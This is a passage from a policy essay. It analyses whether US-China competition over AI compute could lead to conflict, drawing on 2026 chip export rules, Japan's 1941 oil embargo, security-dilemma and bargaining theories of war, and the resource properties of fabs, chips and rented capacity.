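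The administration then acted by regulation. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a rule to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the controls. It took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the main provisions:

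- Exporters need a licence to supply advanced AI chips to any data centre, anywhere in the world, that they know will provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China or another country under an American arms embargo.
- Compute is significant above 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s, which is tiny for a company training a leading model.
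- Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.
- Sales of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand also need a licence, with an exclusion for qualifying American companies.

The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) quotes people familiar with the labs' plans. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute. Its rival Z.AI had hoped to release its next flagship model by the end of 2026, but the rule could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

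The chip rule added to an existing delay at Z.AI, which had fallen behind schedule because American companies became better at preventing distillation, the training of a model on a stronger model's answers. Distillation can partly make up for missing chips, as Deccan Chronicle's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) points out, so losing both at once hurts more. Z.AI has adapted by releasing a model with 750 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned, and says it performs as well as models three or four times the size.

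The rule gives Beijing further evidence that it can lose access at short notice. Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs* (2026) cites experts who expect the rule to strengthen China's drive to make its own advanced chips. When the controls were eased earlier, H200 sales helped Chinese companies in the short term but did not appear to change China's plans, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026). This is a problem for Pham and Scholten's advice, because narrower controls may no longer persuade China to stay dependent. Copeland's theory offers an explanation, since a buyer whose supplier has changed its policy several times in two years has little reason to expect the latest concession to last.

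The trade truce between the two countries is equally uncertain. On 9 November China extended its side of the truce, including its suspension of export controls on some critical minerals, but only until 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends US trade truce by 2 months* (2026). A summit in Shenzhen later that month ended without a further extension, according to the chip historian Chris Miller in The Straits Times' *The chip war's next battleground* (2026). China could therefore bring back its mineral controls five weeks before existing data centres have to comply with the American rule.

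### How China's position differs from Japan's

China has learned to expect denial, as Japan had by the summer of 1941, but it has many more ways to live with it.

| | Japan, autumn 1941 | China, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Production at home | About a tenth of its oil, and little prospect of more | Its own AI chips, far fewer than Nvidia's |
| Other sources | Almost none once the Dutch joined the embargo | Smuggled chips, licensed H200s, rented capacity below the new limit |
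| Hold over the supplier | Very little; its main export to America was raw silk | Rare earths and the magnets made from them |
| Effect of a complete cut-off | The fleet runs out of fuel within two years | Installed chips keep working, but China falls further behind |
| A source it could seize | Oilfields in a weakly defended colony | Fabs that need foreign suppliers |

The most important difference between China's position and Japan's may be China's hold over rare earths, which gave it bargaining power in 2025. Japan had no comparable way to make an embargo expensive for Americans. As long as China has this leverage, it can expect the United States to stop short of a complete cut-off, which keeps Copeland's *p* well above zero. This protection will weaken as the United States and its allies build their own magnet factories.

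China can also increase its chip production, while Japan lacked the reserves to do the same with oil. Growth will be slow for the most advanced chips. Pham and Scholten cite assessments that China will not have a working extreme ultraviolet machine of its own before 2030. But a government that expects to be less dependent in ten years has a reason to wait, whereas Japan's leaders expected to grow weaker every month.

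### Could AI progress set a deadline?

The strongest reason to doubt this comparison is that China might also face a deadline, as Japan did when its fuel was running out. China would face one if its leaders expected their rival's progress in AI to settle the balance of power before Chinese fabs caught up.

Some people in Washington describe the stakes in nearly these terms. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told a Senate committee that AI will be the driving force behind economic growth, innovation and military affairs. The American Action Forum, another think tank, calls access to compute a key factor in how fast AI progresses, and treats limiting adversaries' access as a national security priority. If Chinese leaders believe such statements, they must conclude that the United States is withholding something that will decide how strong each country becomes.

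The American lead in compute would also grow, from about 7 times today to 32 times after three years at the growth rates in the earlier example. So far, a large lead in compute has not produced a matching lead in AI, and AFP reports that Chinese laboratories are gradually catching up with their American rivals. If compute came to matter more, for example because AI systems were doing much of the research, Beijing would find the same ratios far more alarming.

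Even then, the deadline would be much less definite than Japan's. A Japanese admiral could calculate when the oil would run out by dividing the amount in storage by the rate at which the fleet burned it. Nobody can calculate when a lead in AI will become irreversible, and Chinese leaders may doubt that it ever will. This uncertainty makes it harder for advocates of war to insist that time is running out. But it also means that an American breakthrough could suddenly convince Beijing that it had only a year or two left.

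China's conduct so far doesn't suggest that its leaders think they are in this position. Its regulators are considering a ban on having advanced chips made abroad, which would slow its laboratories now to build up its own industry for later. A government that expected AI to settle the balance of power by 2028 would be more likely to take every foreign chip it could get. If Beijing dropped such plans and started buying and smuggling chips even at the expense of its own manufacturers, that would be better evidence that its leaders believed they faced a deadline than their public statements.

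## Does competition over compute create a security dilemma?

Competition over compute could become dangerous even if neither the United States nor China wants a war. Each might build data centres only to protect itself, yet see the other's data centres as a threat. This would be a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another less safe and provoke a response. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis 1978) explains what makes such a dilemma severe or mild.

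States can seldom protect themselves with measures as harmless to others as bars on a house's windows. Britain relied on imports before the First World War, so it needed a navy that could prevent a blockade, but any such navy could also threaten other countries' trade. Jervis adds that Japan would have lost its motive for seizing foreign supplies if an international authority could have guaranteed access to them, but none could.

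### Can anyone tell what a data centre is for?

In Jervis's account, the severity of the dilemma depends on whether attacking is easier than defending, and on whether other states can distinguish offensive preparations from defensive ones. Together these give four situations:

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive preparations look the same** | The most dangerous case. States that want only safety behave like aggressors. | States alarm each other, but all of them can still be fairly safe. |
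| **They look different** | States can arm without threatening anyone, but aggression may succeed. | The safest case. Aggressors reveal themselves and will probably fail. |

Jervis thinks the top right cell fits most of history. Europe before 1914 came close to the top left cell, although its leaders had misjudged the technology. Trenches and machine guns strongly favoured the defender, but leaders expected the attacker to win because of Bismarck's quick victories decades earlier. Leaders' beliefs about the balance between offence and defence can therefore matter as much as the balance itself.

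Data centres are very hard to classify as offensive or defensive. The owner can use the same chips to answer customers' questions, look for flaws in an enemy's software or help design weapons, and can switch between these jobs without changing the building. Satellite images may show how big a data centre is and roughly how much power it uses, but not which programs it runs.

The clues that helped states judge older weapons don't help with data centres. Experts at a disarmament conference between the world wars agreed that weapons unable to move under their own power were defensive, as fortresses are. A data centre can't move either, but its operators can use it against computers anywhere in the world. Jervis also notes that a new railway alarms neighbouring states more if it has no commercial value, because only an army would want it. Data centres have obvious commercial value, so a military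 programme could share one with paying customers and attract little attention.

It is less clear whether AI favours attack or defence. In cyberspace, an attacker can use a model to find flaws, and a defender can use the same model to find and fix them first. The outcome may depend on how quickly people install the fixes. Even battlefield evidence may not settle such questions. Five years after the 1973 Arab–Israeli war, Jervis still could not say whether new anti-tank missiles had given defenders the advantage.

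Nuclear weapons matter more than cyberattacks to the balance between the United States and China. Jervis treats mutual deterrence as equivalent to a strong defensive advantage, because an attacker would be destroyed in return even if its attack succeeded. As long as both countries can retaliate, a lead in AI won't let either conquer the other, which for now puts compute in the top right cell of Jervis's table, where defense has the advantage. It would move to the top left, where offense has the advantage, if AI enabled one side to find the other's missile submarines or disable its missiles before launch. Deterrence also protects a country's homeland better than it protects anything else, and the two governments disagree about whether Taiwan is part of China's homeland.

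### The temptation to strike first

Weapons that are easy to destroy can create pressure to use them before the enemy strikes. Data centres are large, fixed and fragile, so if armed forces came to depend on a few of them, each side might fear losing its own in the first hours of a war.

Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* shows how this fear can eliminate a peaceful bargain. In the earlier example, state A had a 60 percent chance of winning, war reduced A's payoff by 0.1 and B's by 0.15, and any share for A between 0.5 and 0.75 would keep the peace. Suppose striking first raises either side's chance of winning by 10 percentage points. A now needs at least 0.6 to refrain from attacking, and B will attack if A gets more than 0.65. If the advantage is 15 points, A needs at least 0.65 but B will attack if A gets more than 0.6, so no division would keep the peace.

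Fearon doubts that the first-strike advantage is ever that large in practice. Even in July 1914, leaders did not think that one side would want to attack no matter what deal they made. He expects first-strike advantages mainly to make other disputes harder to settle, by leaving less room for agreement.

*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024) models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. In the model, the states are best off when defence has a large advantage, but a moderate offensive advantage can be worse for them than an extreme one. An AI breakthrough that slightly favoured attackers could therefore still be a serious problem.

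### Why a state's share may matter more than its amount

Missile submarines are a useful contrast to compute. A country needs only a certain number of missiles to threaten a rival's cities, and submarine-launched missiles are of little use against other submarines. Jervis argues that when both sides rely on missile submarines, each can ignore how many the other builds.

Some uses of compute are harmless. A hospital's software works just as well however many chips a rival country owns. In a contest, though, the rival's compute matters as much as one's own. Suppose that two states, A and B, compete to find flaws in each other's networks, and that each state's chance of winning equals its share of their combined compute. If A has 6 units and B has 4, A's chance is 60 percent. If both double their compute, their chances stay the same. If only A doubles, its chance rises to 75 percent and B's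 falls from 40 to 25, although B has lost no chips.

B could ignore this if extra compute stopped being useful beyond some amount. But according to IAPS, no company working towards advanced AI has ever had "enough" compute, since developers also need it for experiments and generating training data. There is no sign yet of a level at which either country could comfortably stop.

The proportional formula probably exaggerates the value of a large share, because America's sevenfold advantage in compute has given it only a modest lead in AI. But a large share can matter politically even if it has little military value. Jervis observed that if either superpower believed having more missiles helped in a confrontation, that belief would make it more willing to stand firm, so the extra missiles would help. He thought American officials could weaken this effect by consistently calling extra missiles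 a waste of money. Many American officials argue publicly that leadership in AI will be decisive, which encourages both countries to compare how many chips they have.

### When do states race, and when do they hold back?

In 1903 a British army memorandum considered whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain built one, it would gain a defensive advantage. If only Russia did, Britain would be much worse off. If both did, they would have spent a lot of money for nothing. The memorandum concluded that Britain should build but, as Jervis points out, never mentioned the possibility that neither country would.

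The same four outcomes apply to data centres. In this table, 4 is a state's best outcome and 1 its worst:

| This state | Its rival | Payoffs that produce a race | Payoffs that allow restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Holds back | 3 | 4 |
| Builds | Holds back | 4 | 3 |
| Builds | Builds | 2 | 2 |
| Holds back | Builds | 1 | 1 |

The two sets of payoffs differ only in whether a state prefers a lead or mutual restraint. If both states prefer a lead, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by building whatever its rival does, so they race and get 2 each, when mutual restraint would have given them 3. If both prefer mutual restraint, they are in a stag hunt, and each does best to hold back if it expects its rival to do the same.

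In a stag hunt, the outcome then depends on how much the states trust each other. If the payoffs are treated as quantities, a state should hold back when it thinks its rival is more than 50 percent likely to do the same. If falling behind would be a disaster, worth −2 instead of 1, it needs to be more than 80 percent sure. If falling behind would hardly matter and is worth 1.8, about 17 percent is enough. Jervis similarly argues that states that can survive being cheated can cooperate more easily, because they can wait to see what the other side does.

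Even a prisoner's dilemma can end in cooperation if the two sides expect to play it many times, since each can punish the other for cheating. Fearon explains why this may fail, using the example of two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight. Neither can count on punishing a betrayal later, because the betrayal would kill him. Leaders who think the winner of an AI race will dominate permanently are in a similar position, while leaders who expect the lead to change hands have more reason to cooperate.

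The present competition looks more like the prisoner's dilemma. American policy is to seek a lead, and companies in both countries would build data centres for profit even if their governments had no dispute. Mutual restraint could become more attractive if both governments came to fear losing control of very advanced AI, because that would endanger the leader too.

Misreading a rival's motives can make a security dilemma worse. When the US Senate considered the NATO treaty in 1949, Secretary of State Dean Acheson said that any country which felt threatened by it should remember that "the guilty flee when no man pursueth". A government that reasons this way treats its rival's alarm as proof of bad intentions. American officials could make the same mistake if they took every Chinese effort to obtain chips as preparation for aggression, when fear of being cut off would explain much of it. Jervis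 also warns of the opposite mistake. Britain understood the security dilemma well in the 1930s, and for that reason treated Hitler for too long as an insecure leader with limited grievances.

### Why a declining state might attack

The security dilemma arises because states can't be sure of each other's motives, but a commitment problem can lead to war even between states that understand each other perfectly. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that if power shifts far and fast enough, the rising state will want to break any generous terms it has offered. A declining state that foresees this may attack first, which is called preventive war.

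An invented example shows how large the shift has to be. Two states dispute a prize worth 1 in each of two periods. War now would do the declining state damage worth 0.2 and settle who gets the prize in both periods. War in the second period would do it damage worth 0.1. If there is no war now, the rising state makes the offer in the second period, and it offers just enough to prevent war.

| For the declining state | Chance of winning falls from 0.6 to 0.4 | Chance of winning falls from 0.8 to 0.1 |
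|---|---|---|
| War now | 2 × 0.6 − 0.2 = 1.0 | 2 × 0.8 − 0.2 = 1.4 |
| Peace: the most it can get now | 1 | 1 |
| Peace: what it will get later | 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 | 0.1 − 0.1 = 0 |
| Peace: total, at most | 1.3 | 1.0 |

When the declining state's chance of winning a war falls from 0.6 to 0.4, the rising state can keep the peace by giving it at least 0.7 of the prize now. When the chance falls from 0.8 to 0.1, even the whole prize now is too little. Both states would still prefer to war a deal that gave the declining state 1.5 over the two periods and the rising state 0.5, since the rising state would get only 0.2 by fighting if war also cost it 0.2. But the declining state would have to receive 0.5 of its 1.5 in the second period, when it would be too weak to insist on anything.

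The cost of war matters as much as the size of the shift. With the larger shift, war stops being worthwhile once it costs the declining state more than 0.6. A war between nuclear powers could cost far more than any prize, so the example applies better to a limited war that leaders think they can control. The example may also make peace look too easy, because it assumes that the rising state will give up everything now if necessary, which few governments would do.

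*War as a Commitment Problem* finds the same mechanism in disputes over things that affect future bargaining power, and chips are a good example. If China feared decline, the United States could reassure it by selling it more chips, which would slow the decline directly, while money might not. But the chips would help China by making it stronger later, which is why Washington restricts their sale.

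### Could AI shift power that fast?

Monteiro and Debs (2018) point out in *An Economic Theory of War* that large and rapid shifts in economic power are extremely rare. An economy growing by 10 percent a year takes about seven years to double, which gives rivals time to respond. AI could be an exception if it speeds up its own development.

The best public evidence comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It spent 11 weeks in 2026 examining research at Anthropic, a leading American AI company. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to help from AI. Its estimate of the pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 times when it includes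 other companies' models. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, discusses what might follow. If the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year. Whether it will compound is very uncertain, but even a constant twofold speedup would matter if only one side had it. A country that started three months ahead and progressed twice as fast as its rival would be 15 months ahead after a year, measured at the rival's pace.

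The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* concludes from Fearon's theory that there is a significant risk of war before one state develops superintelligence. The theory supports this conclusion if three doubtful conditions hold: the rival sees the breakthrough coming, believes it will be decisive, and thinks an attack could stop it.

So far, rivals have stayed close to the leader. Hsiao's Council on Foreign Relations article puts the American lead over China at months, not years, and says the Chinese model Kimi K3 alarmed Washington in July. Kimi is an open-weight model, so anyone can download it. In December, Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best open-weight model, a newer Kimi, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. Epoch AI estimated in October that the gap in cybersecurity was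 six to seven months. Ideas and models spread quickly enough that a leader would have little time to turn its advantage into military power.

Armed forces also take time to adopt new technology because they have to test it, connect it to their weapons, train people to use it and change their plans. In 1940 both France and Germany had tanks, but Germany concentrated its own for a breakthrough, while France lacked a concentrated reserve that might have stopped them. Jervis uses the case to show that the same weapon can serve attack or defence. The case also suggests that owning a technology matters much less than knowing how to use it. This is only partly reassuring, since France fell in six weeks to an army that had learned faster, and a state with slightly worse AI could also gain a sudden advantage by using it better.

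Outsiders can't easily tell who is ahead. Public comparisons leave out unreleased models, and Hsiao accepts that the size of the American lead is hard to assess. This uncertainty can help keep the peace if both governments expect their relative position to improve, because then neither has a reason to attack early, but it becomes dangerous if both expect to fall behind. The evidence makes a rapid shift in AI capability plausible, but a great power's chances of winning a war would fall from 0.8 to 0.1 only if that shift reached its rival's armed forces before the technology spread.

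### The talks of 2026

The United States and China have taken some steps towards restraint. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May but signed nothing, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026). *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the two governments held their first official AI dialogue in September, even as Trump publicly rejected guardrails. When Xi visited Washington later that month, the governments agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which differ mainly in that the White House calls all AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term.

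On 19 November the leaders met again in Shenzhen and agreed on "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The American rule on renting chips abroad took effect the same day.

An incident channel could prevent a war that begins because a government mistakes an accident or a criminal's attack for the start of an offensive. It does nothing about the race itself, because neither country has agreed to limit its chips, its data centres or the models it trains. The talks have made progress where both sides gain from cooperation, but have not addressed their relative strength.

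States have sometimes agreed on relative limits. In 1922 Japan accepted a navy three-fifths the size of America's, and the United States promised not to fortify its Pacific islands. Japan's fleet was then too small to win far from home, and the American fleet would have had trouble attacking Japan without nearby bases. The agreement still led to a quarrel over shares. In 1930 Japan wanted 70 percent as many heavy cruisers as the United States, which offered 60 percent. A Japanese spokesman took this as a sign that the Americans wanted to keep the option of attacking.

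### What verification would have to show

Governments could count warships in 1922, but an agreement on compute would first require a reliable count of chips, including smuggled ones and those in secret or foreign data centres. That count would be hard to get. The upper end of Epoch AI's estimate of the compute smuggled into China is more than five times the lower end.

Inspectors would also have to learn what the chips were doing, at least well enough to tell a commercial service from the training of a banned model. They would have to find out quickly, because if world compute keeps growing by a factor of 3.3 a year, a state that secretly kept expanding at that rate for six months would have about 80 percent more compute than one that had stopped.

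Jervis thinks inspection can calm immediate fears and give warning of danger, even though it can't guarantee a rival's future intentions. He also recommends replacing one large bargain with a series of small ones, so that a state loses little if the other side cheats. The two governments could, for example, start by letting inspectors count the chips at one large data centre in each country.

Secrecy would be a serious obstacle at every step. Anthropic voluntarily let METR examine its research but did not give it unrestricted access to internal systems. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers move faster. Chinese inspectors would want the same kind of evidence, and the United States would have even more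 reason to withhold it. An agreement would therefore need ways to confirm how much compute a country has and broadly how it uses that compute, without revealing how its best models work.

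## Which properties make a resource conflict-prone, and which does compute share?

Compute is hard to count partly because it takes different forms. A fab stays where it was built, a finished chip fits in a suitcase, and a company can rent computing capacity remotely. These forms might also cause different kinds of conflict. Researchers have studied similar differences among oil, diamonds, timber and crops, though mostly in civil wars.

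### Which resources feature in civil wars

In the late 1990s the economists Paul Collier and Anke Hoeffler found that countries dependent on exporting raw materials had more civil wars. According to the geographer Philippe Le Billon's *The Geography of "Resource Wars"*, they put the risk at 23 percent for a country whose raw material exports equalled 26 percent of its GDP, and at 0.5 percent for a similar country with none. One explanation was that raw materials were an easy source of money for rebels. James Fearon's *Primary Commodity Exports and Civil War* found that small changes to the data undermined the result, although oil producers did have a higher risk. He thought this was because oil states tend to be weak for their level of income, and because control of the state or of an oil region is a tempting prize. *A Closer Look at Oil, Diamonds, and Civil War* (Ross, 2006) found that between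 the early 1970s and the late 1990s, civil war became much more likely in countries producing oil, gas and diamonds.

Le Billon distinguishes resources by where they are and how people extract them. Oilfields and deep mines occupy small areas and need large investments, so the government usually controls them. Timber and alluvial diamonds, which diggers can sift from riverbeds, are spread over large areas and need little equipment, so rebels can use them to fund themselves. In Angola, the government earned money from offshore oil that the UNITA rebels couldn't reach, while UNITA earned as much as $3 billion from diamonds in the 1990s, so both sides could afford to keep fighting.

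Le Billon (2009) writes in *Natural Resource Types and Conflict Termination Initiatives* that a resource is more lootable when it is valuable for its weight, easy to produce and spread over a wide area. He cites Fearon's finding that civil wars lasted about five times longer when rebels relied heavily on contraband such as drugs or gems.

Only some of this applies to states. A navy can seize a drilling platform, even though rebels can hardly loot offshore oil. An invading state also has engineers and banks, so the need for skill and capital deters it less. Legality matters to states as well as rebels. Le Billon points out that buyers of a legal resource pay a recognised government more than they pay rebels. A conqueror whose rule other states reject would also get a lower price.

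Koubi, Spilker and colleagues (2014), in *Do natural resources matter for interstate and intrastate armed conflict?*, reviewed research on conflict within and between states. They found weak support for the idea that scarcity causes conflict and some evidence that abundance does. *Natural Resources and Conflict*, a meta-analysis of more than 900 estimates from 41 articles, found that both scarcity and abundance raise the risk of conflict within states. It also found that researchers' choice of measures and models greatly affected whether they found a link. The distinction between scarcity and abundance only partly applies to compute, because the United States has plenty of chips and China is short of them.

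There is less evidence on states. Macaulay and Hensel (2013), in *Natural Resources and Territorial Conflict*, expected territorial claims to be more hostile when they involved non-renewable or militarily useful resources, since one side's gain would be the other's loss. Markowitz (2023), in *Arctic Shock*, rejects the common assumption that states short of resources have the strongest interest in seizing them. Bareis (2024), in *Interstate resource conflicts*, studied pairs of states from 1962 to 2010 and found that states dependent on foreign oil started fewer militarized disputes when their supply networks were more diversified.

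### Nine properties

Together with the cases of oil, water and rare earths, this research suggests nine properties to compare:

- Fixed location: whether the resource has to stay where it is. If it does, an attacker knows where to find it and the owner can't move it out of reach.
- Contested ownership: whether more than one state can claim the place where the resource is. This raises the risk of military clashes.
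- Ease of capture and use: whether an attacker could take the resource intact and benefit from it. The easier this is, the greater the temptation.
- Concentration of supply: how few sellers there are. Concentration makes each source a bigger prize and gives sellers more power to coerce buyers.
- Substitutability: how well and how quickly buyers can switch to something else. Good substitutes lower the risk.
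- Storability: whether buyers can build up stocks. Stocks let a state wait out a cut-off, although they also give an attacker something to seize.
- Depreciation: how fast the resource loses value. This makes it less worth capturing but may encourage a state to act sooner.
- Military value: how much the resource strengthens armed forces. This raises the risk, because a state then has reason to worry about its rival's supply as well as its own.
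- Expandability: whether people can make more. This lowers the risk if the new supply arrives in time and reaches the states that lack it.

The table compares three natural resources and three forms of compute on these properties. The entries are judgements about typical cases, so a particular oilfield or river may differ.

| Property | Oil | River water | Rare earths | Fabs | Finished chips | Rented capacity |
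|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed location | Yes | Yes, though it flows across borders | Yes for mines, mostly for plants | Yes, once built | Only after installation | Not for the user |
| Contested ownership | In some seas and borderlands | Often | Rarely | In Taiwan | Rarely | No, but access is |
| Ease of capture and use | Moderate | Low | Low | Very low | High for a state with data centres | Very low |
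| Concentration of supply | Moderate | High within a basin | High in processing | Very high | High | High among owners, lower among hosts |
| Substitutability | Moderate | Good where desalination is affordable | Low at first | Very low | Moderate | Moderate |
| Storability | High | Moderate | High | None | Possible but costly | None |
| Depreciation | Very slow | Very slow | Very slow | Moderate | Fast | Immediate |
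| Military value | High | Low | High | High but indirect | High | High while access lasts |
| Expandability | Limited by geology | Limited | Yes, over years | Yes, over years | Yes, as far as fabs allow | Yes, given chips and power |

A fab can't be moved, but its owner can build the next one elsewhere. Le Billon notes that manufacturers have this option and miners don't. Only the fabs in Taiwan are on land that a rival claims, and an invader could hardly use them without foreign supplies. TSMC makes nearly all leading AI chips and replacing a fab takes years, so customers have no other fab to turn to soon. A fab's unused capacity can't be stored for later. Its machines age gradually and can still make simpler chips after newer fabs overtake them. A fab's military value is indirect, because armies need the chips more than the fab itself.

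Finished chips are easy to carry and valuable for their weight. A used H100 cost up to $50,000 in mid-2024, according to IntuitionLabs, a technology consultancy. A card weighs a little over a kilogram, so its price per kilogram is in the lower part of Le Billon's range for gems. Oil, by comparison, cost about 12 cents a kilogram in the 1990s. Once installed, though, chips rarely move. *The Second Contract*, an investment newsletter (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), reports that loan agreements bar the cloud companies CoreWeave, IREN and Nscale from selling their AI servers in the ordinary course of business.

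It is usually clear who owns finished chips, because customers usually order them before TSMC makes them. Chips are easier to capture than to use, since running them takes power, cooling, networking and expert staff, as Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* points out, but China already has these. Nvidia's large market share concentrates supply, although older chips can replace new ones for many jobs. Companies could store chips but would lose money by leaving them idle. TSMC holds only about two and a half days' worth of finished goods, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Even if all the world's new compute came from that stock, an invader would get about 270,000 H100-equivalents at recent growth rates, roughly a sixth of what China already has. Chips have military value because an army can run them as easily as a company can. Their supply can grow only as fast as fabs and memory makers can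 increase output.

Customers who rent compute aren't tied to one location, because they can send work to any data centre that will accept it. Nobody disputes who owns the machines, so disputes are about access, and a customer could capture the machines only by invading the host country. Five American companies own most of the world's AI compute, though they and smaller firms rent it out from many countries. A customer can switch to another provider or buy its own chips, if any are available, but it can't store computing time for later. Armed forces can use rented chips but can't count on keeping them. Owners can add capacity once they have chips and power, but customers may book it before it opens. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported that customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online until August or September 2026.

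### How quickly do chips lose their value?

AI chips usually become outdated before they break. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, notes that Google's cloud service retired its last P100 chips after nine years and Microsoft's retired the V100 after eight, although the chips still worked. At one American supercomputing centre, staff replaced less than 1 percent of their H100s a year. The widely quoted H100 failure rate of 9 percent a year, from a Meta study, counts interruptions to a job, most of which a restart can fix.

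Investors disagree about how long AI chips stay profitable. Large cloud companies spread the cost over five or six years in their accounts, and Amazon cut its estimate from six years to five for some equipment in 2025. Chris Brightman of the investment firm Research Affiliates argues that AI hardware loses its economic value in about three years, once its revenue no longer covers the costs of buying, running and financing it (Fortune, 2026). Princeton CITP similarly expects that running Nvidia's H100s where power is limited will stop making sense as the newer Blackwell chips spread.

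Market evidence from 2026 supports a longer estimate of a chip's useful life. SemiAnalysis found that rental prices had recovered, though most observers had expected a steep fall. Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* reports that customers have rented A100s, which Nvidia launched in 2020, under contracts that run into 2029. It attributes this longer life to power constraints, which Princeton CITP expected to shorten it. They could both be right at different times. An old chip that already has a power connection is worth keeping while new chips and data centres are scarce, but once new chips are plentiful, the owner can get more work from the same electricity by replacing it.

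Old chips can also move to less demanding work. SiliconANGLE describes a typical chip as spending two years training models, two years answering users' requests in real time, and two years on jobs that can wait. An army could reuse chips in the same way, so captured chips might stay useful to it for longer than one would guess from their resale price.

For a state that cares about its rank, seized chips depreciate much faster, because their share of world compute shrinks as the total grows. If world compute keeps growing by a factor of 3.3 a year, chips that make up 10 percent of the total today will make up 3 percent in a year and less than 1 percent in two, even if they all still work. Those yearly shares add up to about 14 percentage points, however long the chips last. An oilfield that supplied 10 percent of the world's oil for 20 years would total 200, so by this measure seized chips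 are worth far less than the oilfield.

While the fabs keep running, a state that wants to seize chips can wait, because next year's chips will replace the ones that have lost value and be an equally good target. It has reason to hurry if the supply is about to move out of reach, or if its leaders think the next year or two will decide who dominates AI. Depreciation may also tempt the state that is ahead to press its demands while its lead in chips lasts, because that lead fades unless it keeps buying.

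### Does it help that people can make more?

Compute is both expandable and concentrated, because the world makes far more AI chips each year but few companies can make the best ones. Growth in production hasn't made the chips cheap. IAPS calculated in 2025 that, adjusted for inflation, a flagship Nvidia chip cost three times as much as one had five years earlier.

How fast a state that is behind would need to expand its compute depends on how long it is willing to wait to catch up. The United States has about seven times as much compute as China. If American compute keeps growing by a factor of 3.3 a year, China would have to multiply its own more than sixfold a year to catch up in three years, or about fourfold a year to catch up in ten. Both rates are extremely high, but the second is much closer to what the world has achieved. The possibility of making more chips should therefore reassure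 leaders who think they have a decade to catch up, but it should do little to reassure those who think they have only until 2029.

Because chips are manufactured, states also compete over the means of making them. An oil exporter can't sell its geology to another country, but a lithography company can sell the machine that would let a customer do without imported chips. American export controls therefore cover chipmaking equipment as well as chips. With access to equipment restricted, the fact that chip supply can be expanded reduces the risk of conflict less than it would for a good that anyone could learn to produce.

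### Who controls rented compute?

Remote access gives a state much of the benefit of chips without possessing them. A Chinese laboratory can send its data to a data centre in Southeast Asia, train a model there and download the result, without smuggling or capturing any hardware. The newsletter Cape Fear Advisors describes a chip as "specific, immobile and dated" but an hour of its work as fungible, meaning that one hour can replace another. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, calls the chips themselves fungible and says they could serve as collateral for loans, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang says Nvidia's AI chips carry "the lowest" risk*. He has an obvious interest in that claim, and the newsletter's distinction fits installed chips better.

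A tenant depends on the owner of the chips, who can close its account, on the host government, which can cut off the electricity, and on the US government, which can stop the owner from serving certain customers. Gulf governments have proposed "digital embassies", which would let foreign governments and companies keep data and systems in a Gulf data centre under their own laws, as CSIS explains. This might stop a host from reading the data, but it wouldn't give the tenant control over the power supply.

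Renting from several countries limits what a state loses if one host cuts it off, but doesn't protect it from a rule that binds all the hosts. Suppose a state rents 100 units of capacity. If ten hosts supply 10 each, it loses 10 units when any one of them withdraws. If one host supplies 91 and nine others supply 1 each, the average loss is still 10, but the worst is 91. Bareis expects a state to feel more secure with the even distribution, but also notes that suppliers may depend on a third state, as they do for AI chips. The American rule of November 2026 applies to data centres anywhere in the world, so all ten hosts could turn the same customer away for the same reason, and for the best chips the customer effectively has closer to one supplier than ten.

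A cut-off of rented compute would take effect much faster than an oil embargo, because oil already at sea can still arrive after an embargo begins. The immediate losses would be unfinished training runs and services that needed the rented machines. A laboratory that had already downloaded a trained model could keep running it on whatever chips it had left.

While remote access lasts, it should therefore make conquest less attractive, because a state that can rent compute has less reason to seize it. It also lets the United States deny compute without force. If China trained military models in a third country during a war, Washington could press the data center's owner to close the account instead of bombing a neutral state. But a cut-off could show Chinese leaders how little of their compute they controlled, and make chips on their own soil seem much more valuable.

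### Why the properties don't add up

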